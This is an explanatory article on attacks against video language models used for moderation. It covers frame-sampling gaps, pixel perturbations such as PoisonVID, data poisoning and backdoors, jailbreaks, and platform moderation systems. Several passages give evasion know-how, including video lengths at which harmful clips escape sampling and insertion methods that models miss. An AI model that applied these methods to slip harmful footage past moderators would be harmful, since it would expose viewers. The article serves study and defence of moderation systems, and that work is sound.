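# Security and poisoning attacks on video language models

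## How does a video language model read a video, and where can an attacker reach it?

A video language model (VideoLLM) is a language model that takes a video and a text prompt and answers in text. People use these models to summarise lectures and news footage, search surveillance recordings and ask questions about a clip, and platforms increasingly use them to check user uploads. Anyone can download and run open models such as InternVL3.5, the LLaVA-Video family and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 are commercial models that outsiders can use only through an interface.

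Research into attacks on video language models is new. It covers models that miss harmful footage, misread a video after someone has changed its pixels, carry a hidden behaviour from planted training data, or help with requests they should refuse. Most experiments used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), which researchers can run on their own hardware. How each attack works depends on the steps between the video file and the answer.

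### From video file to answer

A two-minute clip at 30 frames per second has 3,600 frames. Encoding all of them would take too much memory and computing time, so a VideoLLM begins with frame sampling, which selects the few frames it will process. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler that keeps 16 evenly spaced frames of such a clip. The sampled frames are eight seconds apart, and the other 3,584 have no effect on the answer.

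*Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts samplers into three families by how they choose frames. Uniform sampling takes frames at equal time intervals, whatever the video shows. Semantic similarity sampling starts from a denser set of frames and removes near-duplicates. Prompt-guided sampling scores frames for relevance to the prompt and keeps the highest scorers.

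The chosen frames go to the visual encoder, a neural network trained on large collections of captioned images. It divides each frame into small square patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. These vectors become visual tokens, which represent parts of a frame inside the language model, much as text tokens represent words or parts of words.

Most models then reduce the number of visual tokens per frame to save computation, a step called token compression. For example, if the encoder produces a 14×14 grid of 196 vectors, averaging each 2×2 block leaves a 7×7 grid of 49. Fine detail suffers most, because an object that fills only one of the four cells in a block contributes only a quarter of the average. Some models compress much further, such as LLaMA-VID, an earlier open model that keeps two tokens per frame.

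A projector, usually a small neural network, converts the visual tokens into the vector format that the language model uses for words. In some models the same component also reduces the number of tokens. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that merges every 2×2 block of encoder output into one token in the language model's format. *VTCBench* (2025), a test of how well such models handle long inputs, gives the example of an 896×896-pixel image. Patches of 16×16 pixels form a 56×56 grid, or 3,136 vectors, which merging reduces to 784 tokens.

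Finally, the language model receives the visual tokens and the prompt tokens as one sequence and generates its answer. Qwen3-VL also places a text timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames, which helps the model connect an event with a moment in the video.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways that harmful footage can get lost in this process. In omission, the sampler picks few or no harmful frames, so the model has little or nothing to report. In suppression, the sampler does pick harmful frames, but their content is lost during compression or when the language model combines image and text. Cao and colleagues attribute such failures to sparse sampling, heavy compression and a language model that gives text more weight than images.

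### The token budget

Every language model has a limit on the length of its input, and frames compete with the prompt for the space:

N·P + L ≤ B

Here N is the number of sampled frames, P the number of tokens per frame, L the length of the prompt in tokens and B the input limit. Early versions of GPT-4 had an input limit of 8,192 tokens. *B-VLLM* (2024), a paper on a model that balances frame count against detail, notes that 32 frames at 256 tokens each fill this limit and leave no room for a question. At 576 tokens each, the same 32 frames take 18,432 tokens. Compressing each frame into fewer tokens allows more frames to fit. With a prompt of 100 tokens, the 8,192-token limit allows 41 frames of 196 tokens or 165 frames of 49.

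Input limits have since grown a great deal. Qwen3-VL accepts 262,144 tokens, and *VideoNet* (2026), a test of action recognition, lists just over a million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The trade-off remains because longer inputs cost more, so developers set tighter limits of their own. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that allows at most 24,576 visual tokens per video and between 128 and 768 per frame, which is enough for 32 frames at the highest detail or 192 at the lowest.

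The reduction in tokens per frame is clearest in long videos. *NEST* (2026), a test of how well models follow film plots, measured 106,000 to 115,000 visual tokens when Qwen3-VL processed a film as 768 frames. That is roughly 140 to 150 tokens per frame, compared with 784 for the single image above. An uploader chooses a video's length, and so has some influence over how sparsely a capped sampler covers it.

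### How current models sample frames

The number of frames a model receives now ranges from a handful to thousands. Cao and colleagues describe fixed counts of 8, 16 or 32 frames as the norm among the open models they examined, and research still uses such counts. For example, *LDDR* (2026), a study of frame selection, tested Qwen3-VL-8B with 8 frames and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 32. Other set-ups sample frames at a fixed rate. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of video-editing skills, Qwen3-VL received two frames per second up to a maximum of 2,048, while InternVL3.5-8B received 32 frames for any video.

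The number and resolution of the frames a model receives depend on the test set-up as much as on the model. *NEST* requested one frame per second for Qwen3-VL, but the preprocessing software capped this at 768 frames per film, or about 0.13 frames per second. *VideoNet* gave InternVL3.5 up to 48 frames, GPT-5 up to 56 and GPT-5.4 up to 256, and attributed some of its limits to computing costs. For videos over 80 seconds, *MEDit-Bench* tiled four consecutive frames into each image it gave GPT-5, which kept the frame count but reduced the resolution. A result for Qwen3-VL or GPT-5 therefore means little unless the reader knows how many frames the model received.

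If a sampler spreads N frames evenly from the first moment of a video to the last, an attacker can fit a four-second clip entirely between two of them once the video lasts longer than 4·(N − 1) seconds.

| Frames | Example | A four-second clip can escape in videos longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Qwen3-VL-8B in *LDDR* | 28 seconds |
| 32 | InternVL3.5-8B in *MEDit-Bench* | 2 minutes 4 seconds |
| 256 | GPT-5.4 in *VideoNet* | 17 minutes |
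| 768 | Qwen3-VL in *NEST* | 51 minutes |
| 2,048 | Qwen3-VL in *MEDit-Bench* | 2 hours 16 minutes |

Dense sampling helps when the model is also good at searching the frames it receives. Willison (2025) quotes a test from the Qwen3-VL report in which the developers inserted one conspicuous frame into a long video and asked a question about that frame. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, found the frame every time in videos of up to 30 minutes and 99.5% of the time in videos of about two hours. However, the question directed the model to the frame, and nobody was trying to hide it.

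Gemini has the most detailed public documentation on this point of any commercial model. Google's developer guide, *Video understanding*, as it stood in September 2026, gives a default sampling rate of one frame per second, which developers can change. Each frame takes 258 tokens, or 66 at low resolution, and sound adds 32 tokens per second. A model with an input limit of a million tokens can take about an hour of video at high resolution or three hours at low. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* gives a different figure for one model, with a default of 70 tokens per frame. At one frame per second, a four-second clip within a video supplies about four frames, however long the video is. Google warns that the default rate can miss detail in fast action. Cao and colleagues say Gemini 1.5 Pro samples 16 frames per video, an older figure that still appears in the attack literature but does not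 describe the current models.

Google has also added an alternative to fixed frame rates, announced on 1 September in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026). In this mode, the model uses the prompt to decide which parts of a video to load, at what frame rate, and whether to use frames, sound or transcript. Doshi and Lučić report up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy. Developers have to switch the mode on, and Google plans to bring it to the Gemini app and to a question-answering feature on YouTube. The mode matters for security because the footage the model examines depends on the content of the video and the wording of the prompt. An uploader cannot alter a fixed schedule of one frame per second, but does supply the transcript and pictures that guide an adaptive search. Whether anyone can exploit this in Gemini is an open question.

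### Three attackers

An uploader to a moderated platform controls only the video file, because the prompt, the sampling method and the model are all on the platform's servers. The uploader can splice harmful footage into a harmless video, overlay it on the picture, or add an adversarial perturbation, which is a small computed change to pixels that alters what a model does while a viewer notices little or nothing. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called PoisonVID, which shifts each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. It lowers the relevance scores of harmful frames so that a prompt-guided sampler passes them over. The platform is the obvious target, but a viewer who reads an automatic summary instead of watching the whole video is exposed in the same way.

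Data contributors act earlier, before the model is finished. They supply training examples, and they can attack through data poisoning, which means planting examples that make the trained model misbehave. A common form installs a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. Developers are exposed to this because they need more data than they can produce themselves. The Qwen team, for instance, took image captions from the web. *LLM Security* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models, notes that some training sets include examples submitted by users.

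Studies disagree about how much access such an attacker needs. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) assumes full access to the training data and some influence over the training process, which would suggest an insider. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), which studied text models, assumes an outsider who contributes 3% of the examples in one fine-tuning set and has no access to the model. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) studied models that take images and text. It poisoned at most 5% of the data used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 and tested five kinds of planted behaviour, including refusing harmless requests, inserting the attacker's text into an answer and naming one object as another.

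The user of a chatbot supplies both the video and the prompt, reads the answer, and can try again with a different pair. A user's typical attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. Users can also perturb their own videos. They have more freedom than an uploader, who has to prepare a file without knowing what question the model will get. One person can hold several of these positions, and a public video made to mislead a moderator may later end up in a training set.

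Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, distinguish white-box access, where the attacker can inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations, from black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. With grey-box access, the attacker knows part of the model, such as the visual encoder. Both studies by Cao and colleagues use "black-box" more strictly, since their uploader never queries the target model while preparing the video.

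An attacker in that position can still use a transfer attack, which is prepared on one model and used on another that the attacker cannot inspect. PoisonVID does this with publicly available models. Liu and colleagues observe that an attack made for one model may fail on another even when the two have similar designs, so researchers have to show in each experiment that the attack transfers.

### Two meanings of "poisoning"

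*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey of the safety of large models, gives the standard definition of data poisoning and backdoor attacks as the manipulation of training data to make a model fail later, in use. Work on VideoLLMs also uses "poisoned" to describe attacks on models that are already trained. The PoisonVID paper refers to poisoned videos and a poisoned sampler, but its attack only alters a video shown to the model and doesn't change the training data or the model's weights. Here, "poisoned upload" means this second kind of attack, and "data poisoning" refers only to planted training examples.

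Researchers working on text models had already begun to use the word "backdoor" more broadly. The same 2026 survey includes among backdoor attacks a method that involves no training, in which the attacker plants a few documents in a database that a finished model searches for information.

The right remedy depends on whether the attacker has tampered with the video or the model. Checking the sources of a training set does not stop a poisoned upload, because the model itself is sound. If the platform removes the video, that ends the threat from it. A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, so after one video containing the trigger is removed, another can still activate it. An attacker needs only an account on the platform to upload a poisoned video, whereas data poisoning works only if the developer collects and uses the planted examples.

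### What the success rates measure

A common measure in this literature is the harmfulness omission rate, the share of videos with inserted harmful footage in which the model says there is none. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents* measures it by asking the model a direct question, such as whether the video contains violence, and counting every "no". The rate includes suppression as well as omission, because a "no" does not show where the evidence was lost. It also doesn't measure false alarms, so a model that answered "yes" for every video would score zero, the best possible result.

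The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, which differs between studies. The PoisonVID paper counts an attack as successful if the model fails to recognise the inserted event or describes it wrongly. In jailbreak studies, success means a harmful answer, and in backdoor studies it means that the trigger produces the planted behaviour. Zhu and colleagues instead report a harmful detection rate, so a low rate means a successful attack.

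Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, even when they have the same name. One reason is that models fail even without an attack. In *BackdoorVLM*, a model trained with no poisoned data scored 35.6% on the measure for jailbreaks and zero on those for the other four behaviours, so a score of 40% would be strong evidence of an attack's effect on any of those four but almost no evidence for jailbreaks. The PoisonVID paper likewise compares each result with the same model's performance on unperturbed videos, because models differ in how much they recognise without an attack.

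Each main result in that paper rests on 200 videos, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points near a rate of 90%. But the researchers built those videos from only 10 harmful clips per category, so it is less certain than the small error suggests that the figure would hold for other violent or criminal footage. Comparisons within one study, where the prompt, the number of frames and the clips stay fixed, are much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

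## How do platforms use these models to moderate user-generated video?

Platforms had automated much of their moderation before video language models arrived. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that Meta removed more than 20 million Facebook and Instagram posts for violent and graphic content in the June quarter of 2025, and caught 97% of them before they reached users. Automated systems probably found most of these. The older systems are mainly classifiers, small models that score a post against a fixed category such as nudity. Platforms are now adding language models that can process pictures, speech and on-screen text together, and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has begun to retire its classifiers.

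### What language models add

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning-Enhanced Domain-Adaptive Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models* that short-video platforms usually train a separate classifier for each moderation issue. A policy team writes guidelines for one issue, such as sexually suggestive content. Annotators label a large set of videos by those guidelines, and engineers train a small model on the labels. When the guidelines change or a new problem appears, the platform has to repeat the process. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *UNIVID* that ByteDance had more than 1,000 such models before it replaced them with a single one. The classifiers produced only scores, so human reviewers had little idea why a video had failed.

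Classifiers also struggle with context. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that classifiers reliably flag explicit harm but often miss subtle misinformation or suggestive imagery. Some rules depend on what an uploader has done with the material. For example, a film clip normally counts as unoriginal content but may be acceptable if the uploader adds substantial commentary or humour (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *IPS*). A platform can include such a rule in a language model's prompt and change it without retraining the model.

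However, a model can be generally capable without knowing a platform's rules. Wang, Sun and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on four kinds of violation, using about 1,000 videos for each, half of which broke the rules. It classified 64% to 76% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The open model LLaVA-OneVision-7B did no better than guessing on unoriginal content. After further training on captions, questions about the guidelines and worked reasoning, its accuracy on that category rose to 80%. Its accuracy also rose from 71% to 77% on shocking graphic content, which the further training did not cover.

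### The cost of checking every upload

The largest platforms receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day. Yang and colleagues estimate that processing a million videos costs $4,830 with GPT-4.1 and $3,444 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 100 million videos a day, Gemini would cost about $126 million a year.

Many of these videos are harmless, which is why some platforms use a moderation cascade, a system in which a cheap model screens all uploads and passes a small share to a more expensive one. If screening costs c per video, the large model costs m per video and the screen passes on a share p, the average cost per upload is

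c + p·m

A screen that sends only 2.5% of videos to the large model cuts the cost of running that model by 97.5%, but it also misses some violations. If the screen sends on 90% of violating videos and the large model recognises 90% of those, the system finds 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Improving the large model cannot raise the total above 90%, because it never receives the rest. An uploader who gets a video past the screen does not have to deceive the large model.

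### TikTok's Filter-And-Refine cascade

TikTok's cascade has a "router" that uses little compute and a "ranker" that uses more. The router converts each new video into an embedding, a vector that summarises its content, and compares it with a bank of "seed" videos that represent known risks. Clustering software picks some of the seeds, and annotators choose others. Videos that resemble a seed go on to the ranker, and the router filters out the other 97.5% of traffic. Staff can respond to a new kind of violation by adding seeds, without a labelled training set. The router's obvious weakness is that it may miss violations that resemble no seed. Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it can cause missed detections, but they give no figure for how many violations it discards.

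The ranker is a LLaVA model built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral-7B. Such a model normally writes free text, which is awkward for a system that needs a decision on each video. TikTok's engineers trained it to answer moderation questions with a single token, "yes" or "no". Before it produces a token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The engineers take the scores for "yes" (y) and "no" (n), ignore all the others and convert the two into a probability:

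p(yes) = eʸ / (eʸ + eⁿ)

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, while a lead of 2 for "yes" gives 0.88. The platform can then act only on videos whose probability is above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more violations, and staff can change the threshold without retraining the model.

The training set had 300,000 examples, split equally among general questions about images, detailed video captions and moderation decisions. Training took about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The moderation examples amounted to 2% of the human-labelled data that the older classifier had needed.

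Wang, Shi and colleagues compared the models' F1 scores on 50,000 videos. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged videos that break the rules) with recall (the share of rule-breaking videos that the model flags). The older classifier scored 36.8%, LLaVA without the extra training 31.3% and the trained ranker 61.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the platform's own data. All 50,000 videos came from the router's output, so the scores do not account for violations that the router had already discarded.

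TikTok then ran live comparisons on 12 kinds of violation. Automatic moderation actions rose by an average of 41%, ranging from 22% to 66% depending on the kind of violation. Precision across the system also improved by 19%, so the cascade was probably catching more real violations, not just raising more false alarms.

The paper's abstract puts the computing cost at 1.5% of running the large model on every video. This is hard to reconcile with the reported 2.5% of traffic that the router sends to the ranker, which should cost about 2.5% of full deployment, plus the cost of the router. The paper does not explain the difference, but the system would be affordable at either figure.

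### UNIVID: a language model for all traffic

ByteDance's UNIVID instead runs a 7-billion-parameter model on every upload. The company made this affordable by using a fairly small model and storing its numbers at reduced precision. Yang and colleagues report a cost of $180 per million videos, about a nineteenth of the Gemini figure. One H100 processor handles 5.7 videos per second, so about 200 of them could process 100 million videos a day if uploads arrived evenly.

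UNIVID writes a caption of up to 150 words instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. The caption mentions details relevant to the platform's rules, for example that three men are riding on one motorcycle. Other parts of the system reuse the caption, and a human reviewer can read it to see what the model detected. UNIVID produces the caption by sampling frames uniformly, compressing their visual tokens and passing them to a Mistral language model. It therefore shares the weaknesses of uniform sampling and, according to the paper, can miss a violation confined to a single frame.

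Commercial models often refuse to describe footage that breaks platform rules, so they are an unreliable source of training captions. ByteDance had GPT-4o draft captions, then paid annotators to correct errors and link each violation to the relevant policy. It also used commercial models to improve the descriptions of known evasion tricks, such as split-screen video.

The moderation system has three stages:

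- The Risk Filter combines the caption with the title, on-screen text and other signals. It passes on any video whose score exceeds the threshold for at least one policy.
- The Moderation Actor makes the decision. Its main component, UNIVID-Lite, has about 1 billion parameters and learned from a million in-house videos to answer "approve" or "violation" and name the policy. A companion model, UNIVID-RAG, looks up the three most similar cases among about 100,000 past violations and adds them to its prompt, which helps with rare violations.
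- Trend Governance reuses stored outputs to recognise new fads, such as a challenge that involves pouring hot water, from fewer than 50 examples.

The prompt for UNIVID-Lite includes the video's title, the uploader's nickname and profile text, a transcript of the speech, and any text on screen. The uploader supplies all of this, so they have more influence than an attacker who controls only the pictures. Yang and colleagues do not report testing whether text in these fields can change the moderation decision.

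They tested the captions on an in-house set of 17,210 videos, two-thirds of them violating, and measured how many of the rule-breaking events each model mentioned. UNIVID mentioned 54.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.1% and GPT-4.1 36.1%. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, an open model with a similar design but no moderation training, mentioned 13.0%. Gemini also judged the captions and may have favoured its own. The paper claims that UNIVID beat GPT-4.1 in every category, but its table shows GPT-4.1 ahead on misinformation and deception, by 57.6% to 50.1%. UNIVID's captions leave out almost half of the rule-breaking events, although the system can still catch some of those videos through other events or signals.

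In simulated tests of the whole system, leakage, a measure of missed violations weighted by views, fell from 0.255% to 0.146%. The "overkill" rate, which the paper does not define but which concerns action against acceptable videos, fell from 35.4% to 22.3%. The results from live traffic cover only the Risk Filter. After ByteDance added UNIVID to it, the volume of violations found rose by 11.5% and precision increased from 35.9% to 75.6%.

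In simulation, UNIVID-Lite caught 51.1% of the violations that had previously got past moderation, with a precision of 85.4%. With UNIVID-RAG, which looks up past cases, the system caught 53.6%, but precision fell to 78.3%. ByteDance also uses UNIVID outside moderation, to produce keywords that help advertisers avoid unsuitable videos.

### Guiding questions and specialised models

The IPS method, also from TikTok, addresses a model's tendency to grasp what a video shows but overlook the details on which a rule depends. During training, engineers place several simpler questions before the final one, such as whether the post mentions an adult product. The model learns to answer all of them, but an error on a guiding question counts only a tenth as much as an error on the final decision:

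total loss = final loss + 0.1 × (sum of the guiding-question losses)

Human moderators can also check the intermediate answers when they doubt a decision. On a dataset of nudity and sexual activity, IPS modestly raised the F1 score of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 56.6% to 57.7%. The choice of questions mattered more in tests on a 0.5-billion-parameter version trained with a fifth of the data, where well-chosen questions raised the score from 48.6% to 53.0% and poor ones lowered it to 47.1%.

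Liu, Sun and colleagues then compared an IPS model with an older classifier for 14 days on 10% of TikTok's traffic. Views of inappropriate content fell by 0.22%. For sexually suggestive content, they report a fall of 0.3% in the results and 1.3% in the discussion of ethics. The 41% rise from Filter-And-Refine is much larger, but it is a rise in moderation actions, not a change in views. A platform can act on many more videos and barely change what people watch, for example if few people would have seen the extra videos.

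Specialised training matters even more for small models. *Xuanwu* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model from Hello Group, a Chinese operator of social apps. The model handles text and still images, and video is planned. On 5,881 manually reviewed examples in seven categories, its average recall was 94.4%, compared with 48.0% for InternVL3.5-2B, a general model of the same size. Its recall was lowest for vulgar content, at 79.1%.

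Spammers already try to evade moderation by hiding contact details in images as tiny lettering, faint watermarks or handwriting, hoping to draw users to other services. In a test on 2,504 such images, Xuanwu read 82.8% of the prohibited characters and Gemini 2.5 Pro read 76.7%. Gemini had no special training for the task, and Hello Group had used it to help prepare Xuanwu's training data. When the text was blended into an AI-generated picture, Xuanwu read only 32.8%.

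To find such small details, Xuanwu divides an image into as many as 12 tiles and adds a smaller copy of the whole image. Each of these takes 256 visual tokens, so one image can take 3,328, as many as Qwen3-VL used for more than 20 frames of a film in the *NEST* test. Few platforms could process every frame of a video in this much detail, so text that Xuanwu can read in a still image may be harder for a video model to detect.

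### How accurate are the models compared with people?

Most of the figures above come from platforms that tested their own systems. *AI vs. Human Moderators* is an outside evaluation by Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), who work at Zefr, which sells brand-safety services to advertisers. Brand safety means keeping a company's adverts away from content it does not want them to appear beside, which is a narrower task than enforcing a platform's rules.

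The researchers collected 1,500 videos in a dozen languages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. They covered three topics in equal numbers: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Within each group, some videos belonged to the risk category and others did not. Professional reviewers labelled the first 60 seconds of each video. Six models received the same 60 seconds, along with the title, description, thumbnail and speech transcript, and answered yes-or-no questions without extra training. Gemini received the video file, while the GPT and Llama models received selected frames.

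| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |

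Gemini 2.0 Flash found as many risky videos as the human reviewers but raised far more false alarms. GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms but missed 36% of the videos about death, injury and conflict. All the models mistook a Japanese video about caffeine addiction for drug content, and two made the same mistake with a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer". The human reviewers' score may be somewhat generous because a senior member of the same team checked their work. Several generations of newer models have since been released, so current ones can probably do better than the table shows.

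False alarms would be a bigger problem on a real platform. In this sample, 55% of videos were risky, and the published scores imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 23% of the safe ones. If only 1% of uploads were risky and the error rates stayed the same, then among 100,000 uploads the model would correctly flag 980 videos and wrongly flag about 22,500, so only 4% of its flags would be right. About 29% of the human reviewers' flags would be right. A router helps reduce false alarms as well as cost, because it raises the share of violating videos among those the large model checks.

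Much of the models' accuracy came from words. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.87 with or without the pictures, and Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped from 0.91 to 0.86 without them. In 89% of the risky videos, the reviewers found signs of risk in at least two of the text, the speech and the pictures. An uploader can remove several of these clues by giving harmful footage a bland title and no speech. High scores on ordinary videos are therefore weak evidence that a model will recognise harm from the pictures alone.

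### Meta's rollout and the dispute over quality

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside companies for moderation and more on AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the company had begun testing tools built on large language models. In a statement carried by TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*, Meta said its AI systems had found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams in early tests, with over 60% fewer errors. It also said people would keep a key role in the highest-risk and most complex decisions.

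Meta replaced about half of all human review requests with language models in 2025 and plans to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's summary of a June Financial Times report (*Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) applies the 90% target to staff, but the target is for review requests. The figures cover all kinds of content, and Meta has not published a separate figure for video.

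Meta says that in tests since March its models have made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. The newspaper expects the change to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta says it is making the change to improve quality. Employees dispute Meta's account. One told the newspaper that the models still remove harmless posts or quietly limit their reach, and that the company has too little oversight for such a rapid change. The rollout has already led to redundancies, especially among contractors.

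The public evidence is not enough to settle the disagreement. The 13% reduction in errors was reported without a starting rate, so errors could have fallen from 10% of decisions to 8.7%, or from 1% to 0.87%. The reported figures also don't separate wrongful removals, which the employee complained about, from missed violations. The much larger improvement Meta reported in March was for a single category of content.

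Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation, but The Decoder reports that the company recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The switch makes transfer attacks on Meta's moderation less predictable. Meta trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers, so the models may repeat those reviewers' mistakes.

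## Why can harmful footage in plain sight go unreported?

The main study of unreported harmful footage is *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, which Cao and colleagues published in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026. They inserted violence, crime or pornography into ordinary videos, where any viewer would notice it. When they asked five open models whether it was there, the models answered "no" most of the time.

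### The experiment

Cao and colleagues took 200 videos at random from LLaVA-Video-178K, a public dataset. They also collected ten clips each of violence, crime and pornography from research datasets and from websites such as YouTube, and paired every ordinary video with a random clip from each category. They inserted the clips in three ways:

- As a segment, the clip replaces four seconds of the original at a random point and fills the whole screen.
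- As a corner picture, the clip plays at the bottom right throughout the video. It has a fifth of the frame's width and height, so it covers 4% of the area.
- As an overlay, the clip covers the whole picture throughout the video at 50% opacity, so that a viewer sees both scenes at once.

The researchers ruled out single-frame flashes and changes too faint for a person to see.

The models were LLaVA-Video-7B, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-NeXT-Video, VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video. Each answered a yes-or-no question about the inserted category. The table gives the harmfulness omission rate (the share of "no" answers), averaged over the five models.

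| Insertion | Violence | Crime | Pornography | Lowest rate for one model and category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-second segment | 99% | 91% | 100% | 78% (LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B, crime) |
| Corner picture | 98% | 87% | 76% | 41% (LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, pornography) |
| Overlay | 93% | 82% | 93% | 61% (LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B, crime) |

The miss rate was above 90% in 31 of the 45 combinations of model, category and insertion. The lowest, 41%, was for pornography in the corner, but the model with that score answered "no" to every overlaid video in all three categories. Cao and colleagues suggest that the LLaVA models did better on corner insertions because they preserve more spatial detail. Larger models did not reliably do better, as the 32-billion-parameter model missed 79% of corner pictures on average, compared with 71% for the smaller version.

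### Three design flaws

Cao and colleagues trace the failures to three features of the models' design. The first is sparse sampling, which can miss a harmful segment that falls between two sampled frames.

The second reason is token compression, which can obscure a picture in the corner of the video even though it appears in every frame and sampling cannot miss it. On a 14×14 grid, a corner picture with a fifth of the frame's width and height covers the equivalent of about eight of the 196 patches. After the model averages each 2×2 block, the picture covers the equivalent of about two of the remaining 49, and some of the blocks it falls in also contain parts of the surrounding scene.

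The third flaw is weak use of visual evidence, which the researchers call "modality fusion imbalance". When the language model combines visual tokens with text, it may rely more on the text and on familiar language patterns than on the picture. The overlay tests for this flaw because it covers the whole picture in every frame, so neither a gap between frames nor the loss of a small region should hide it.

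The tests do not fully isolate each flaw. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that weak use of visual evidence could also contribute to misses with the segment and the corner picture. They attribute the overlay results to this flaw alone, but the visual encoder may lose some of the harmful content before the language model is involved, because a blend of two scenes looks unlike most pictures in the encoder's training data.

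Models often missed the harmful footage even when it was more prominent. When the researchers raised the overlay's opacity from 30% to 70%, two models improved slightly and the other three barely changed. The lowest miss rate at 70% opacity was still 42%. In a separate test on 50 videos, LLaVA-Video-7B missed at least 20% of corner pictures until they filled a quarter of the frame (half its width and half its height).

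For crime, that model's omission rate kept fluctuating as the clip grew from 60% of the frame's width and height to 100%, where it completely covers the original video. The model may therefore have missed some of the crime footage because it does not classify it as a crime, however clearly it appears.

### How much can sampling explain?

With 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video, including the first and the last, the gap is eight seconds. A four-second segment contains one of the frames if it starts during the four seconds before that frame, which is true of about half of all starting points. For a video of T seconds, N frames and a segment of d seconds that is no longer than the gap between frames, the chance that the segment contains a frame is

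p = d·(N − 2) / (T − d)

The formula leaves out the first and last frames because a segment contains them only if it starts or ends exactly with the video. For 16 frames from a two-minute video, p is 4 × 14 / 116, or 48%. The next table shows other cases calculated the same way.

| Frames | One-minute video | Two-minute video | Three-minute video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| 8 | 43% | 21% | 14% |
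| 16 | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 68% |

A model that received 16 frames and reported every harmful one would miss 52% of two-minute videos. The five models' average omission rates for segments ranged from 93% to 100%. If a model always answers "no" when it has received no harmful frame, then its omission rate O is

O = (1 − p) + p·m

where m is the share of videos it misses even though it has received a harmful frame. With p at 48%, an omission rate of 93% implies that m is about 85%. In other words, the model failed to report the footage in most of the cases where it had the evidence.

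This estimate depends on the number of frames, which Cao and colleagues do not state for these tests. They list the usual settings as 8 or 16 frames for VideoLLaMA2, 16 for ShareGPT4Video, 4 to 64 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, and one frame per second for LLaVA-Video. At four frames, sampling alone would produce an omission rate of 93% in two-minute videos. At eight frames, it would produce 79%, enough to account for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B's 78% omission rate on crime. The estimate is therefore strong evidence that sampling is not the only cause for most of the models, but weaker evidence for LLaVA-NeXT-Video.

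The PoisonVID experiments provide firmer evidence because Cao and colleagues fixed the number of frames at 32. They tested LLaVA-Video-7B, VideoLLaMA2, ShareGPT4Video and three newer models on six categories of harm. With uniform sampling, the models failed to recognise a four-second harmful clip in 93% to 99% of videos. In a related measurement on 48 videos, uniform sampling selected an average of 0.92 harmful frames per video. The models therefore usually had one harmful frame and still failed.

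The clips also contained PoisonVID's pixel changes, but these probably had little effect with uniform sampling. In a smaller test of Qwen3-VL-8B with uniform sampling, the failure rate was 87.5% for every type of pixel change, including random noise.

Sampling still matters because models can easily overlook one harmful frame among 32. When a prompt-guided sampler picked out most of the harmful frames in unperturbed clips, the same six models missed the harmful content in only 11% to 25% of videos.

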